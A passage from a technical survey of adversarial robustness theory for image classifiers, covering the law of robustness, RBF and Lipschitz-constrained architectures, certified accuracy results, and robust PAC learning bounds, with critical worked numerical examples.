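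The comparison has other weak points, most of which are acknowledged in the paper. The law concerns training error and ℓ2 changes, while the experiments measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ changes. It is also unclear what σ² should be for a dataset with few wrong labels. The law needs some noise, because without it even a small class of functions might contain a smooth one that fits the data perfectly.

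The isoperimetry assumption matters just as much. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2023) drops it and requires only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1. The bound then falls from √(nd/p) to √(n/p), which for the CIFAR-10 example is 0.18 instead of 10. The paper also proves a bound of order n^(1/d) for models of any size, but for CIFAR-10 this is 1.004. Without isoperimetry, therefore, neither bound gives a reason to think 1.5 million parameters are too few. Wu and colleagues note that about a million parameters have been enough to fit CIFAR-10 robustly, which agrees better with their order-n requirement than with nd.

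### Extensions of the law

The law does not hold in general without limits on the size of the weights. Bubeck and Sellke constructed a three-layer network with a single adjustable parameter that can fit at least three quarters of a set of random labels with a moderate Lipschitz constant. The parameter is an extremely large number that encodes the choice of function. For networks with one hidden layer, however, Bubeck and two other colleagues had conjectured that the law holds for weights of any size. Such a network with m hidden units has about md parameters, so the bound becomes √(n/m), and a smooth fit needs roughly one hidden unit per training point.

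*A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves the conjecture for ReLU and other piecewise-linear units, up to one logarithmic factor. Each ReLU unit bends the function along a flat boundary, and bends along different boundaries cannot cancel each other everywhere. A function with Lipschitz constant L can change its slope by at most 2L at any bend, however large the original weights were, so a finite grid can again approximate the whole class. The paper also constructs a smooth fit with 2n hidden units, which shows that the requirement of about one unit per point is close to the best possible. The conjecture remains open for general activation functions.

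*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes other assumptions. The rate √(nd/p) still holds for inputs with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, for mixtures of very different groups, for models with several outputs (with some loss in one version), and for data in which each input depends on the one before. Peter's constants are explicit, though not optimised. For Gaussian inputs with the n, d and p of the CIFAR-10 example, they give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of at most 0.01, not 10. The law therefore describes how the required model size grows with n and d, but it cannot be used to show that a particular network is too small.

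### Whether a large Lipschitz constant means fragility

A function's Lipschitz constant depends on its steepest point, which may be far from the data. Dohmatob (2021), in *Fundamental tradeoffs between memorization and robustness*, points out that a function could be very steep in a region of almost zero probability and constant everywhere else. This function could be robust in practice despite its huge Lipschitz constant, but only if the steep region is out of the attacker's reach. In high dimensions, even a very unlikely region can be close to most inputs.

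von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, raise another problem. Dividing a classifier's score by 1,000 also divides its Lipschitz constant by 1,000, but no prediction changes. They replaced the Lipschitz constant with the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary, which depends only on the predictions and on where the data lie. For a finite class whose size has logarithm p, with p at least n, they proved that a classifier which fits the training labels better than any function in the class can predict new ones has an average distance of at most about

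√(p/(nd))

in high dimensions, up to constants. In the CIFAR-10 example this is 0.1, the same distance as before, but it now describes typical inputs. The result largely answers Dohmatob's objection for classifiers, though it still assumes isoperimetry and some unavoidable error.

None of these bounds implies that a model with nd parameters will be robust. Wu and colleagues say that size is necessary but not sufficient, and for some models it does not help. Dohmatob studied networks whose hidden weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output weights. When the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, functions that standard regression methods can return and that memorise noisy labels have a typical slope of order √n, even with infinitely many hidden units. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and others that similar models stay fragile at every size,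 but that a different simplified model of network training becomes robust once p reaches about nd.

### Robustness on new data

A smooth fit to noisy labels can be robust on the training points and still do badly on new ones. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, quantify this for squared error. If a function with Lipschitz constant L fits every training label exactly, an attacker with radius r can raise its training error to at most L²r². On new data, the error is at least σ² even without an attack. The gap between robust test error and robust training error is therefore at least

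σ² − L²r²

If 1% of ±1 labels are wrong, σ² is about 0.04. With L = 1 and r = 0.1, the robust training error is at most 0.01 and the gap is at least about 0.03, so roughly three quarters or more of the robust error on new data is missing from the training error. More and colleagues derived a Lipschitz bound from this gap. Over the whole class, the bound has order n^(1/d), the same as the size-free bound of Wu and colleagues. For functions with small error, it also depends on r. Their work connects the law to robust generalisation, but only through the n^(1/d) bound, which is nearly vacuous for images. It does not establish how many parameters are needed for low robust test error.

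Li and colleagues found that the number of parameters needed can be exponential in the dimension d. Their example starts with a grid of points on a plane, with K positions along each of the plane's d − 1 coordinates. They move each point slightly above or below the plane, at random, and label it by its side. The plane classifies every point correctly, and neighbouring grid points are far apart, but an attacker can push every point back onto the plane. A robust classifier must therefore give each of the K^(d−1) grid positions its own arbitrary label, which takes an exponential number of parameters by the VC dimension argument. Allowing a small share of errors does not change the conclusion.

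If g is the smallest ℓ∞ distance between the classes, the required number of parameters is at least of order

(1/g)^((d−1)/6)

With the CIFAR-10 values g = 0.212 and d = 3,072, this is about 10³⁴⁵. No network could be that large, but the theorem guarantees only that some datasets with these values require such a size. Photographs are unlikely to resemble the example, whose labels follow no pattern. Li and colleagues note that even ordinary accuracy can require exponential size if the classes are only assumed to be well separated. Because practical networks classify images well, they conclude that real images must have additional structure.

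One such structure is low dimension. If the data lie on a k-dimensional manifold, a curved surface inside the larger space, Li and colleagues proved that a size exponential in k is enough, apart from a factor of log d in the exponent. Some datasets on such a surface also need exponential size, of order at least

(g · √(d/k))^(−k/2)

This is a much milder requirement when k is small. Li and colleagues cite work that reduced MNIST digits to about 10 dimensions, and Yang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.737 between digit classes. With k = 10 and d = 784, the formula gives less than one parameter, so this lower bound does not rule out any model size for MNIST.

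## Can robustness be built into the architecture?

An architecture determines the size of a network and how each unit responds to its inputs. In an ordinary unit, many small changes to the inputs can add up to a large change in the output, and Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the fragility of neural networks to this effect. A different design could exclude fragile functions from the hypothesis class, so that training can never return one, or it could keep them and make robust functions easier for training to find.

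### Units that respond only near a centre

A radial basis function (RBF) unit stores a point μ, its centre, and computes

exp( −β‖x − μ‖² )

The output of a radial basis function unit is 1 at its centre and falls towards 0 in every direction, whereas the score of a linear unit keeps growing as the input moves further in the direction of its weight vector.

Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an RBF network with no hidden layers on MNIST, using FGSM with ε = 0.25. The network misclassified 55.4% of the digits, but its average confidence in these mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unmodified digits. A linear classifier got 99.9% wrong with an average confidence of 79.3%.

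"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" called RBF networks "naturally immune" because they have low confidence when they are fooled. But a network that mislabels more than half of the attacked digits is not robust by the measure of robust risk, and low confidence helps only if the system may decline to answer. FGSM is also a weak test of whether declining would work, because it takes a single gradient step and does not search for confident mistakes. The RBF design rules out functions that are confident far from every centre, but it still allows functions whose labels change easily.

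RBF units also generalise poorly, because their outputs change under almost any transformation of the input. Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper networks with similar units, but every version that resisted attacks had high training error. Gradient descent did not find functions that were both accurate and robust, though the model class may contain them.

### Deeper RBF networks under stronger attacks

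de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, made deeper networks trainable with a modified unit:

exp( −maxᵢ ( uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ) )² )

Here w is the centre and uᵢ sets how much input i matters. Only the largest term counts, so small changes to many pixels do not add up within a unit. The unit's steepest slope under ℓ∞ changes is about 0.86 times the largest uᵢ, whether it has ten inputs or 784. For a ReLU unit, the steepest slope is the sum of the absolute values of its weights.

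The same shape makes training difficult. If uᵢ = 3 and an input is 1 away from the centre, the exponent is −9 and the derivative of the exponential is about 0.0001, so the centre barely moves. During training, de Alfaro replaced this derivative with a "pseudogradient" that falls much more slowly and is still 0.32 at that point. A second replacement also passed the training signal to inputs close to the maximum. With these changes, a network with three hidden layers of 512 units classified 96.8% of unmodified MNIST digits correctly, compared with 86.4% when trained with true gradients.

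At ε = 0.3, a similar RBF-type network kept 93.3% accuracy under PGD, but this PGD attack was far too weak to show much, because an ordinary ReLU network kept 67.4% under it and only 0.06% under a ten-step version of FGSM. The RBF-type network also kept 93.3% under the ten-step attack, but de Alfaro suspected that its gradients gave little information about where the errors were, which would be gradient masking.

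In *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold (2019) repeated the ten-step attack with pseudogradients, and accuracy fell to 78.9%. Masking therefore explained part of the earlier result. They also proved that some of the robustness was real:

1. Give every pixel the interval from x − ε to x + ε.
2. Compute the smallest and largest output that each unit could produce from those intervals, layer by layer.
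3. Count a digit as robust if the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class.

This method certified more than 80% of the test digits at ε = 0.2. Agrawal and colleagues found that adversarially trained ReLU networks did worse than this under attack, but they trained each network only once, for ten epochs.

The class still contains fragile functions. With uᵢ capped at 3, a change to the input can grow by a factor of about 2.6 in each layer, or 44 over four layers. Because all outputs lie between 0 and 1, the cap alone gives no guarantee for changes larger than about 0.011. The guarantee at ε = 0.2 therefore depends on the trained weights.

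Using RBF units only in the last layer constrains the class even less. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, added such a layer to an ordinary convolutional network and rejected inputs that were too far from every class. They attacked 100 MNIST digits with default settings, aiming for each of the nine wrong labels. With the rejection threshold set for 98% ordinary accuracy, an iterated attack reached an average of 3.9 of the nine labels on the RBF network and 1.0 on the plain network, although the successful changes were 3.5 times as large on the RBF network. Training on noisy digits reduced the 3.9 to 0.8. A stricter threshold reduced it to 0.03 but cut ordinary accuracy to 95%. The layers below were unconstrained, so this design removed few fragile functions, and most of the improvement came from training on noise and rejecting inputs.

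*Approximate Manifold Defense Against Multiple Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes a more demanding test of an RBF-based convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, including an attack designed to break the defence and one that needs no gradients. The paper reports that its best MNIST network clearly outperformed a similar earlier defence.

### Kernel machines

A kernel machine uses every training point as a centre:

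f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ)

With a Gaussian kernel, K has the same form as the first RBF unit above, and training sets the weights α. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compared these models with neural networks on several small image datasets. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, a Gaussian kernel machine trained with logistic loss kept 73.4% accuracy at ε = 40/255, compared with 28.0% for a small convolutional network with adversarial training.

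The choice of kernel does not explain this result. Gaussian kernel machines with the same functional form, but trained with two other losses, kept only 12.5% and 16.2% in the same test, though their kernel widths were tuned separately. The logistic version also had lower ordinary accuracy than almost all the other models. Gaussian kernel machines with enough centres can approximate any continuous function, including fragile ones, so the advantage depends on which function training selects.

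The advantage was also much smaller on CIFAR-10. On four of five randomly chosen class pairs, kernel machines beat fully connected networks by up to four percentage points. A small convolutional network matched the kernel machines under ℓ2 attacks and did better under ℓ∞ attacks.

Yadav and colleagues used PGD and the part of AutoAttack that relies on cross-entropy loss. Croce and Hein had shown that relying on this loss can badly overstate robustness. A black-box attack revealed no gradient masking in the main kernel machines, but it did reveal masking in a fast approximation of the Laplacian kernel, whose high accuracy under gradient attacks was partly due to that masking. Yadav and colleagues concede that attacks developed for neural networks may overestimate the robustness of kernel machines, although they think this unlikely.

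### Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

Some networks enforce a small Lipschitz constant by design. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, explain how this gives a certificate for ℓ2 changes:

1. Bound each layer. For a linear layer, the bound is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. For a ReLU or an absolute value, it is 1.
2. Multiply the bounds. If one layer can at most double a change and the next can at most triple it, the two together can enlarge it at most sixfold. The product over all layers is K.
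3. Divide the margin by K. With two classes, the margin is the size of the score, so the certified radius is |f(x)|/K. With more classes, the margin is the gap between the two highest scores. This gap can change at most √2·K times as fast as the input, so the radius is the gap divided by √2·K.

Suppose a network's three layers have bounds of 1.5, 2 and 1, which multiply to K = 3. A photograph scores 2.1 for "cat", 1.2 for "dog" and less for everything else. The gap between the top two scores is 0.9, so the certified radius is 0.9 / (√2 × 3) = 0.21. Researchers usually report results at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The photograph would be certified only at the smallest of these.

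The product of the layers' Lipschitz bounds can greatly overstate the network's true Lipschitz constant. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a bound of 2 and the product is 4. But together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1 and the certified radius is four times too small. Orthogonal matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Networks built from them are 1-Lipschitz, meaning their Lipschitz constant is at most 1, and their bounds can be tight.

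Louis Béthune and others pointed out in 2022 that 1-Lipschitz networks can still represent any decision boundary. Dividing a K-Lipschitz network's scores by K makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. The constraint therefore doesn't rule out fragile classifiers, but it prevents them from having large gaps between class scores. Training can widen these gaps in an ordinary network by scaling up the scores. A 1-Lipschitz network can have large gaps only if its boundary is far from the data, so a training loss that rewards large gaps also favours robust functions.

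### The problem with ℓ∞ certificates

For ℓ∞ changes, the usual design limits the absolute weights entering each unit to a sum of 1 and follows each layer with an activation function whose slope is at most 1. Bohang Zhang and others proved in 2022 that the resulting certificates can be very weak. A simple case is an image with an odd number d of pixels, each 0 or 1, whose label is the majority value:

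1. Let cᵢ be the most that changing pixel i from 0 to 1 can move the score. The limits on the weights force c₁ + … + c_d to be at most 1, so at least one cᵢ is no larger than 1/d.
2. Choose an image in which this pixel decides the majority. Flipping it must change the sign of the score, but the score moves by at most 1/d.
3. One of the two images therefore has a score no further than 1/(2d) from zero. This is also the largest radius that the method can certify for it.

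With 783 pixels, the limit is 0.0006, although a classifier that rounds every pixel before counting withstands any change below 0.5. A network in the class can withstand changes of almost 0.5 by clipping each pixel to a narrow band around 0.5 and then averaging the results, but its margin is too small to prove this.

Sorting the pixel values solves the problem because it gives their median. The median minus 0.5 is also 1-Lipschitz under ℓ∞, and it equals 0.5 or −0.5 for every such image. Zhang and others therefore proposed networks that sort their inputs.

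### The best certified accuracies

LipNeXt, which Hu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, is a network that is 1-Lipschitz under ℓ2. It uses neither convolution nor attention, which transformers use to combine information from different positions. Attention has no straightforward Lipschitz bound. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution filter applied to a single channel, with the image wrapping around at its edges, preserves all distances only if all its entries are zero except for a single 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts some of its channels by one position and mixes channels with orthogonal matrices.

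The table compares it with BRONet, a convolutional Lipschitz network from 2025. Certified accuracy is the lower bound that the certificates provide on robust accuracy.

| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | BRONet: ordinary / certified accuracy | LipNeXt: ordinary / certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 36/255 | 87.2% / 78.3% | 92.7% / 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 108/255 | 87.2% / 54.5% | 92.7% / 55.8% |
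| CIFAR-100, with generated training images | 36/255 | 61.6% / 49.1% | 63.6% / 55.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 36/255 | 41.2% / 29.0% | 45.5% / 35.0% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 52.3% / 40.7% | 57.0% / 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 1 | not reported | 41.0% / 22.4% |

LipNeXt is much larger than BRONet in every row, with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet compared with BRONet's 86 million. However, BRONet's ImageNet result, unlike LipNeXt's, relies on generated training images.

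The radii are small for large images. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image, moves each value by less than a tenth of one brightness step. Even at this radius, the best network fails to give a correct, certified prediction for almost 59% of ImageNet test images. Randomised smoothing can certify larger models, but its guarantees are probabilistic.

### Comparisons of depth, width and layer type

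Models with different architectures are often trained differently too, so a fair comparison has to hold the training method fixed. Hu and colleagues did this when they varied depth and width, using 400 ImageNet classes and an ℓ2 radius of 1. At a depth of 32 layers, widening the network from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a width of 2,048 channels, increasing the depth from 8 to 64 layers raised it from 22.4% to 26.9%, and doubling the depth to 128 layers brought no further gain.

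These changes also increase the number of parameters. With the total fixed at about one billion, the results were much closer:

| Layers | Channels | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8,192 | 28.6% |
| 16 | 5,792 | 29.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 30.0% |
| 64 | 2,896 | 29.6% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 28.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that 32 layers is the best depth for this size, but the evidence is weak. They report two results for the network with 128 layers and 2,048 channels, 28.9% in this comparison and 26.8% in the one that varied depth alone. They do not explain the difference, which is larger than the gap between the best and worst results in the table. All of these networks are 1-Lipschitz, so they share the same limit on sensitivity to input changes, and changing the shape mainly affected how well training could fit the data with large margins.

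De Alfaro's experiments provide the closest comparison of activation functions in networks without a Lipschitz constraint. ReLU and sigmoid networks with the same layer sizes kept 0.06% and 0.11% accuracy under the ten-step attack, a negligible difference, although they were trained with different losses. Yadav and colleagues compared two convolutional designs under standard training. The large, modern network had higher ordinary accuracy than the small one but lost accuracy faster as ε grew. With either change, the networks could still represent fragile functions, and training did not find robust ones noticeably more easily.

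Replacing convolutions with shifts has a modest effect on certified accuracy when models are of similar size. Without generated training images, a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters reached 71.2% on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, compared with 70.6% for a BRONet with 68 million. The gap grew to 3.4 percentage points at 108/255. Hu and colleagues also report results for seven earlier types of Lipschitz layer, in models with 59 to 83 million parameters trained with generated images, and certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Adding generated images had a much larger effect than the choice of layer, raising BRONet from 70.6% to 78.3% with no change in size.

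## If the class contains a robust function, can a learner find it?

A learning rule turns a finite sample into a function. Some limits on learning rules hold whatever the architecture or optimiser, and these are usually stated in the framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In the robust version, a rule succeeds if there is a number of examples m from which it returns, with probability at least 1 − δ, a function with robust risk of at most α. The same m must work for every data distribution on which some member of the class has zero robust risk.

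Without an attacker, the answer depends on the VC dimension v of the class. If v is finite, a learner can return any member of the class with the fewest training errors. The natural counterpart for robust learning, robust empirical risk minimisation (robust ERM), counts an error on a training example if the function errs anywhere in that example's perturbation set, and returns a member with the fewest such errors. Adversarial training approximates robust ERM.

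### A robust function that no proper learner can find

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues proved that robust ERM can fail even when v = 1, and so can every other proper rule. The smallest version of their construction has three points, x₁, x₂ and x₃, all with the label +, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. The perturbation set of each xᵢ contains a point zᵢ. The class consists of three functions, h₁, h₂ and h₃, where hᵢ labels zᵢ as − and everything else as +. Each hᵢ is therefore fragile at xᵢ and robust at the other two points.

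The VC dimension is 1. The class can't label two points in every possible way, because each function labels only one point − and therefore none labels both −.

Suppose the data come from only two of the three points, with equal probability, and the learner sees one example, x₁. Only h₃ is robust if the other point is x₂, and only h₂ is robust if it is x₃. The sample is the same in both cases, so a proper learner has to guess, and a wrong guess has a robust risk of 1/2. No proper learner can get an average robust risk below 1/4 across the two cases. But a majority vote of all three functions, which lies outside the class, labels every special point + because two members always outvote the third. The vote is therefore perfectly robust whichever two points the data come from.

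A few more examples would solve this small problem, so Montasser and colleagues enlarged it. They used 3m points, drew the data from 2m of them, and included one function for every choice of m fragile points. With m = 10, this gives 30 points and about 30 million functions. No two functions share a special point, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. After m draws, at least half of the 2m points are still unseen. For any proper rule, some choice of the 2m points gives a robust risk above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. They then combined one such block for every m into a single class of VC dimension 1, in which the functions of each block mislabel the points of all the others. As a result, no finite number of examples is enough for a proper learner on every block.

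Each of these distributions is still learnable on its own, because robust ERM returns a robust function once the sample includes all 2m points. But no single sample size works for all of them. The functions are also strange, since each errs only at isolated points in the perturbation sets. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper learning fails in the same way for any interesting class of neural networks.

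### Learning by majority vote

The same paper proves that every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable by an improper rule, which works as follows:

1. Run robust ERM on every subset of about v training examples. This gives a pool of class members.
2. Replace each training example with all its allowed perturbations. There may be infinitely many, but points on which every pool member gives the same answer are interchangeable, so a finite number is enough.
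3. Give each of these points a weight. Add to the vote a pool member that is wrong on less than a third of the total weight, raise the weight of the points it gets wrong, and repeat. This procedure, called boosting, continues until at least 5/9 of the chosen members are right at every point.
4. Keep a small selection of the chosen members. About v* of them are enough for the majority to stay right everywhere.

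Here v* is the dual VC dimension, which reverses the roles of points and functions. It is the largest number of functions in the class whose outputs form every possible combination as the input varies. For linear classifiers, v* is about the same as v, but for some classes it is as large as 2^(v+1) − 1.

The vote works on new data because only a few examples determine it, namely the k examples that produced its members, where k is about v × v*. If k of the m training examples determine a function, and it makes no robust errors on the sample, then with probability at least 1 − δ its robust risk is at most

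(k ln m + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k)

With k = 100 and δ = 0.01, this is about 9% for 10,000 examples and 1.2% for 100,000. The argument does not cover the function that robust ERM returns for the whole sample, because that function may depend on every example.

The rule takes far too much computation to use. With v = 10, v* can be 2,047, which makes k about 20,000. It calls robust ERM on the order of m^v times, or 10⁴⁰ times for 10,000 examples.

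### Reducing the number of examples

Later work removed the exponential dependence on v. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, showed that their 2019 rule was not optimal, gave an optimal one, and found a dimension that determines which classes are robustly learnable. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2025), in *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance*, relaxed the goal by comparing the learner with the class member that does best under perturbations slightly larger than the attacker may use. The number of examples their rule needs is linear in v, and the rule is "almost proper", meaning that it returns a function similar to a class member.

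Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, achieves the original goal with a much simpler rule. The rule draws random subsamples of the training data with replacement, runs robust ERM on each, and takes a majority vote. Its robust risk is of order v/m. About v* subsamples are enough, and the ERM runs can be done in parallel, unlike the rounds of boosting.

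A month later, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) also covered data on which no class member is perfectly robust. For a fixed δ, about v/α examples are enough if a perfectly robust member exists. Otherwise, about v/α² examples are enough to come within α of the best member. Ordinary learning needs the same numbers of examples, up to constant factors.

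When a perfect member exists, their basic rule runs robust ERM on every subset of the training examples and takes a majority vote. Suppose that for q of the m examples, a vote trained without that example would be wrong at one of its perturbations. Call this perturbation zᵢ for example i. The proof limits q:

1. If the vote is wrong at zᵢ, at least half of the subsets without example i give functions that are wrong there. These are at least a quarter of all subsets.
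2. It follows that at least 1/16 of all subsets give a function that is wrong at q/5 or more of the points zᵢ.
3. A subset that includes example i gives a function that is right at zᵢ, because robust ERM fits all perturbations of the examples it receives. A function that is wrong at q/5 particular points can therefore come only from subsets that omit all of those examples. At most a share 2^(−q/5) of the subsets do.
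4. On q points, a class of VC dimension v can produce at most about (eq/v)^v different patterns of errors. Steps 2 and 3 therefore require 1/16 ≤ (eq/v)^v · 2^(−q/5), which is false when q is larger than 60v.

At most 60v of the m examples can fail in this way, however large m is. A new input is as likely to fail as an example the learner left out, so the expected robust risk is at most about 60v/m. For v = 10 and m = 60,000, this bound is about 1%.

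These results do not yet give a practical method for neural networks. They assume that robust ERM finds the best class member exactly, while adversarial training only approximates it. The number of training runs can also be large. Montasser proved that for some classes, any rule that makes fewer than v* calls to robust ERM can have a robust risk above 1/5, no matter how many examples it has. Ordinary learning needs only three calls. The guarantee is also weak for large models. A class that can fit the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with arbitrary labels has a VC dimension of at least 50,000, so 60v/m drops below 1 only with more than three million examples.

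### Data that are easy to classify but harder to classify robustly

Robust and ordinary learning need the same number of examples on the hardest distributions for a class, but the numbers can differ on easier data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies the two Gaussian clouds mentioned earlier, which are centred at θ and −θ in d dimensions. Here θ has length √d, and the noise σ in each coordinate is proportional to d^(1/4). A simple learner multiplies each example by its label and uses the average of the results as the weight vector w of a linear classifier.

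Suppose d = 10,000, each coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and σ = 5. After training on one example, the score of a new input is about 10,000 in the direction of the correct class, with noise of about 2,550, so the classifier is wrong on fewer than one input in a thousand. An attacker who can move every coordinate by ε = 0.25 lowers the score by 0.25‖w‖₁. Most of w is noise from the one example, so ‖w‖₁ is about 40,700. The attack therefore lowers the score by about 10,200 and succeeds on roughly half of inputs. Averaging four examples halves the noise in w. The attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400, and the robust risk falls below 1%.

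In general, this learner needs on the order of ε²√d examples to be robust. If d becomes 100 times as large and σ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), one example is still enough for accuracy, but robustness takes about ten times as many examples as before. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the expected robust risk is close to 1/2. A robust function still exists, since a linear classifier with weights θ easily withstands the attack, but the sample is too small to estimate θ precisely enough.

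This is consistent with Hanneke and Shaeiri. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have a VC dimension of about d, so a guarantee for all distributions requires on the order of d examples, with or without an attacker. On the Gaussian clouds, even robust learning requires fewer examples than that, and ordinary learning is unusually easy.

The number of extra examples needed for robustness also depends on the model class. In a second example by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate of the data is 1 or −1. One example is again enough for an accurate linear classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows roughly as √d at the largest ε their theorem covers. A model that first rounds every coordinate to 1 or −1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so it needs only one example to be robust too. MNIST pixels are mostly close to black or white, and a similar rounding step greatly reduced the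 number of images needed for robust training. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such structure. An adversarially trained network fitted the CIFAR-10 training images even under attack, but had only 47% robust accuracy on test images.

### When the search takes too long

A learner may have enough examples to find a robust function but too little computing time. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) proves that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one, though the search may take exponential time. The paper also constructs a task for which an accurate linear classifier is easy to learn and a robust classifier exists, but no efficient statistical query algorithm can learn a robust one. Such an algorithm receives only approximate averages over the data, much as gradient descent does when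 the loss is averaged over many examples.

A simpler task shows how this can happen. Each input has 100 random coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and its label is the product of the coordinates in an unknown subset. One more coordinate equals 0.01 times the label. An ordinary classifier needs only this last coordinate, but an attacker with ε = 0.02 can reverse its sign, so a robust classifier has to use the subset. About 110 examples are almost always enough to identify the subset, because there are 2¹⁰⁰ subsets and a wrong one fits each example with probability 1/2. But the product over a wrong subset has no correlation with the label, even if the subset is off by a single coordinate, so an algorithm that relies on averages such as this correlation has to test an enormous number of subsets.

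Other algorithms can solve this simpler task quickly by treating each example as a linear equation, so hardness for statistical queries does not rule out every efficient method. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task for which robust learning is hard for all efficient algorithms, under a standard cryptographic assumption. The task does have a classifier that withstands changes about as large as the inputs. These results prove that a robust function and enough data do not guarantee an efficient learner. Both tasks were designed to be difficult, so it is unknown whether image classification is hard for the same reason.

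### Networks of a fixed size

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2025), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, make a broader claim. They argue that training a ReLU network with a fixed architecture produces a network that is either inaccurate or unstable, although accurate and stable networks exist. Their theorem fixes its terms in this order:

1. There is an infinite family of labelling functions. Choose any one of them.
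2. Choose any ε > 0, however small. For this ε, there is an infinite family of data distributions. Choose any one of them.
3. Choose any network size, meaning the number of layers and the widths N₁, N₂, … of the hidden ones, and any whole number q.
4. Draw at least C · ( q(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)… )^(3/2) training and validation points, where C is a constant. A second minimum, C/p³, applies if the conclusion may fail with probability p.

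With probability above 1 − p, some network of the chosen size then labels all the points correctly. But for every network of that size, there is a single change that is smaller than ε, affects at most two coordinates, and causes errors at q or more of the points. A network of another size is correct at every point and in a small region around each one.

In the proof, the correct label depends only on the first coordinate, which is divided into stripes that alternate in label and get narrower towards zero, with edges at, for example, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. The second coordinate is 0 for data points with label 0 and a tiny number δ < ε for data points with label 1. A small network can read the label from the second coordinate, but an attacker can change that coordinate by δ. A stable network has to use the stripes, and the output of a ReLU network of fixed size can change direction only a limited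 number of times along a line. With enough data, the points occupy more stripes than the network can represent.

The failure therefore comes from the model class, as it did with straight lines in the toy problem. No network of the chosen size is both correct and stable at every data point, so even a better learner could not find one.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that there is "no remedy within the standard DL framework", and they include adversarial training in this. For the data in their theorem, they are right as long as the network size stays fixed while the dataset grows. But developers can, and often do, choose a larger network for a larger dataset. The paper also says that a change of method could overcome the instability.

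The theorem's numerical bound is also much weaker than its wording suggests. For two hidden layers of 100 units and q = 1, the theorem requires about a million times C points, and the constants in the proof put C at about 4 million, which makes about 4 trillion points. Even if C were 1, the theorem would guarantee errors at only 98 of a billion points, so it does not rule out a robust risk close to zero. In the construction, the first 100 stripes contain about 89% of the data. A network with 200 hidden units can label these stripes correctly and withstand any change of less than about six millionths per coordinate.

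The stable network's guaranteed radius is only (Cn)⁻⁴, where n is the size of the training or validation set, whichever is larger, divided by p. With C = 1, p = 0.01 and a million points in the larger set, the radius is 10⁻³², while one brightness step in a digital image is about 0.004. If ε is larger than this radius, the theorem does not show that a stable network succeeds where the fixed-size networks fail.

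The proof gives no reason to think that natural data have this form. The families of functions and distributions are infinite, but their members differ only in the positions of the stripes and of the points inside them. The fragile second coordinate has a plausible counterpart in real data, namely features that predict the label well but that an attacker can easily change. But the impossibility comes from adding an unlimited number of ever narrower stripes, and there is no evidence that photographs contain anything similar.

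A second theorem by Bastounis and colleagues limits what algorithms can compute when the training set has at least 3(N₁ + 1)(N₂ + 1)… points, or 30,603 for two hidden layers of 100 units each. For every algorithm, including randomised ones, there are training sets on which some network of the given size nearly minimises the training loss, but the algorithm cannot reliably compute that network's outputs. No algorithm can guarantee a success probability above 1/2, even if it only has to compute the outputs on the training points to within slightly less than 1/4.

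The theorem assumes that an algorithm can read each input to any finite number of digits but never exactly. In the construction, the algorithm therefore cannot be sure whether δ is zero, in which case no network of that size fits the data, or tiny, in which case one does. Digital images avoid this particular problem because their brightness values are whole numbers, which a computer stores exactly. The network that the algorithm fails to compute also relies on the fragile coordinate, so the theorem does not show that stable networks are uncomputable. Bastounis and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can find stable networks when their size may vary with the data.

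## Which function does standard training select?

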